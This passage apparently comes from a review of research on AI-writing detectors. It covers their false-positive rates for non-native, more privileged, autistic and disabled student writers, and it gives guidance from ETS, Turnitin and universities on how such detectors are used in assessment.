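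False positive rates across the 13 detectors ranged from 0 to 100 per cent on the same human-written texts, so a single summary figure is misleading. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review about medical students, reports a median rate of 55.7 per cent for non-native writers in six experiments and 3.2 per cent for native writers. The detector a school uses may have a very different rate.

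Two papers offer reasons for the errors. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) presents evidence that trained detectors mostly measure how typical a text is, much as perplexity does, and argues that neither changes in training nor corrections to individual texts can fully remove the resulting bias. Its argument concerns detectors that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of text, so it need not conflict with the ETS result, which came from detectors tested on the kind of essay they were trained on. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that some apparent differences between groups come from the conditions in which the groups usually write. A strict exam format could make anyone's prose more regular, and Liang's TOEFL essays are practice for a standardised test.

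### Students with more social privilege

Students other than English learners may also write in a style that resembles a chatbot's. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 150,000 college admissions essays with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. Most of the human essays came from Latino applicants to the University of California in 2016 and 2017. The rest came from students who applied to an engineering school at a selective private university just before ChatGPT's release.

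The researchers measured 76 features with LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as verbs and pronouns. They compared the AI and student essays on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic D is the widest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. For example, if 70 per cent of AI essays but 40 per cent of students' essays contain fewer than five verbs per 100 words, D is at least 0.3. The AI essays varied much less than the students' essays.

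They also paired each AI essay with the student essay whose 76 values were most similar, and checked who wrote it. The AI essays were closest to those of applicants with college-educated parents and from areas with more friendships across social classes, which tend to be more common in better-off places. The AI essays were closer to men's, as the abstract reports, only on the features where men and women differed most. They were more often closer to women's when many features were compared at once, or among the public university's applicants.

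Alvero and colleagues did not run a detector, so their study does not show that anyone would accuse these students of using AI. Stowe's results bear on this but are mixed. Economic status had a substantial effect in five of the 16 detectors. Three of these were more likely to flag pupils from better-off families, and two were more likely to flag poorer pupils. Admissions essays are also personal stories, so the resemblance to AI text might not carry over to argumentative essays on topics such as school uniforms.

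### Autistic writers and students with disabilities

Some autistic people report that others mistake their writing for a chatbot's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tests a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2 text, flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 per cent of those from similar general forums. When the researchers cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant but amount to four or five posts in a thousand, and the researchers had to infer from the forum whether a writer was autistic.

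The posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity and more variation in sentence length than the others, which does not fit the usual explanation. The kind of text seems to matter far more than the kind of writer. What appears to be the same RoBERTa detector flagged 93 per cent of the academic manuscripts but fewer than 2 per cent of these posts.

Data on students with disabilities are harder to interpret. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four detectors on American school essays. Three had lower recall for students with disabilities than for other students, and all four had lower recall for English learners. They treat low recall as a risk of false accusation but do not clearly define which texts the measure covers, so only the direction of these differences is usable, not their size.

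Teachers can be unfair without a detector. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino ones. Yet in Stowe's tests the detectors tended to flag Black pupils' essays less often than other pupils', so the style of the essays alone probably doesn't explain the racial gap in the survey.

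### What testing bodies and universities advise

Liang and colleagues strongly advise against using detectors to evaluate students, especially non-native speakers. According to the study of autistic writing, many major universities in the United States and Britain now warn staff against automated detectors, but two-thirds of American teachers in a 2024 survey used them regularly. Turnitin tells teachers to treat its score as the start of a conversation with the student.

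In ETS's *Using AI Detectors to Grade Student Work* (2024), Hao advises teachers not to base a high-stakes decision on a detector alone, and to explain in advance how much AI help each assignment allows. He sets a minimum of 50 words for a reliable verdict, far below Turnitin's 300. He also recommends comparing several detectors. That helps when they disagree, but detectors can also share a mistake, as when all seven misclassified the same 18 TOEFL essays. His advice applies at least as much to style statistics, since Zu's feature-based detector wrongly flagged more human-written essays than the neural network did.

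Hao advises adding keystroke logs or video because people composing a text pause, type in bursts and go back to revise, while someone copying out a chatbot's essay leaves few such traces. Exam software can easily record the writing process. For coursework, Hao suggests combining take-home essays with writing in class, and he wants institutions to set common rules so that the decision does not fall to each teacher.

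A teacher who has a student's supervised writing can compare a suspicious essay with that instead of with averages from other writers. But a student with a week and a dictionary may well use more varied words and longer sentences than in a 40-minute class essay, so the teacher would need to know how much other students' writing changes between the same two tasks.
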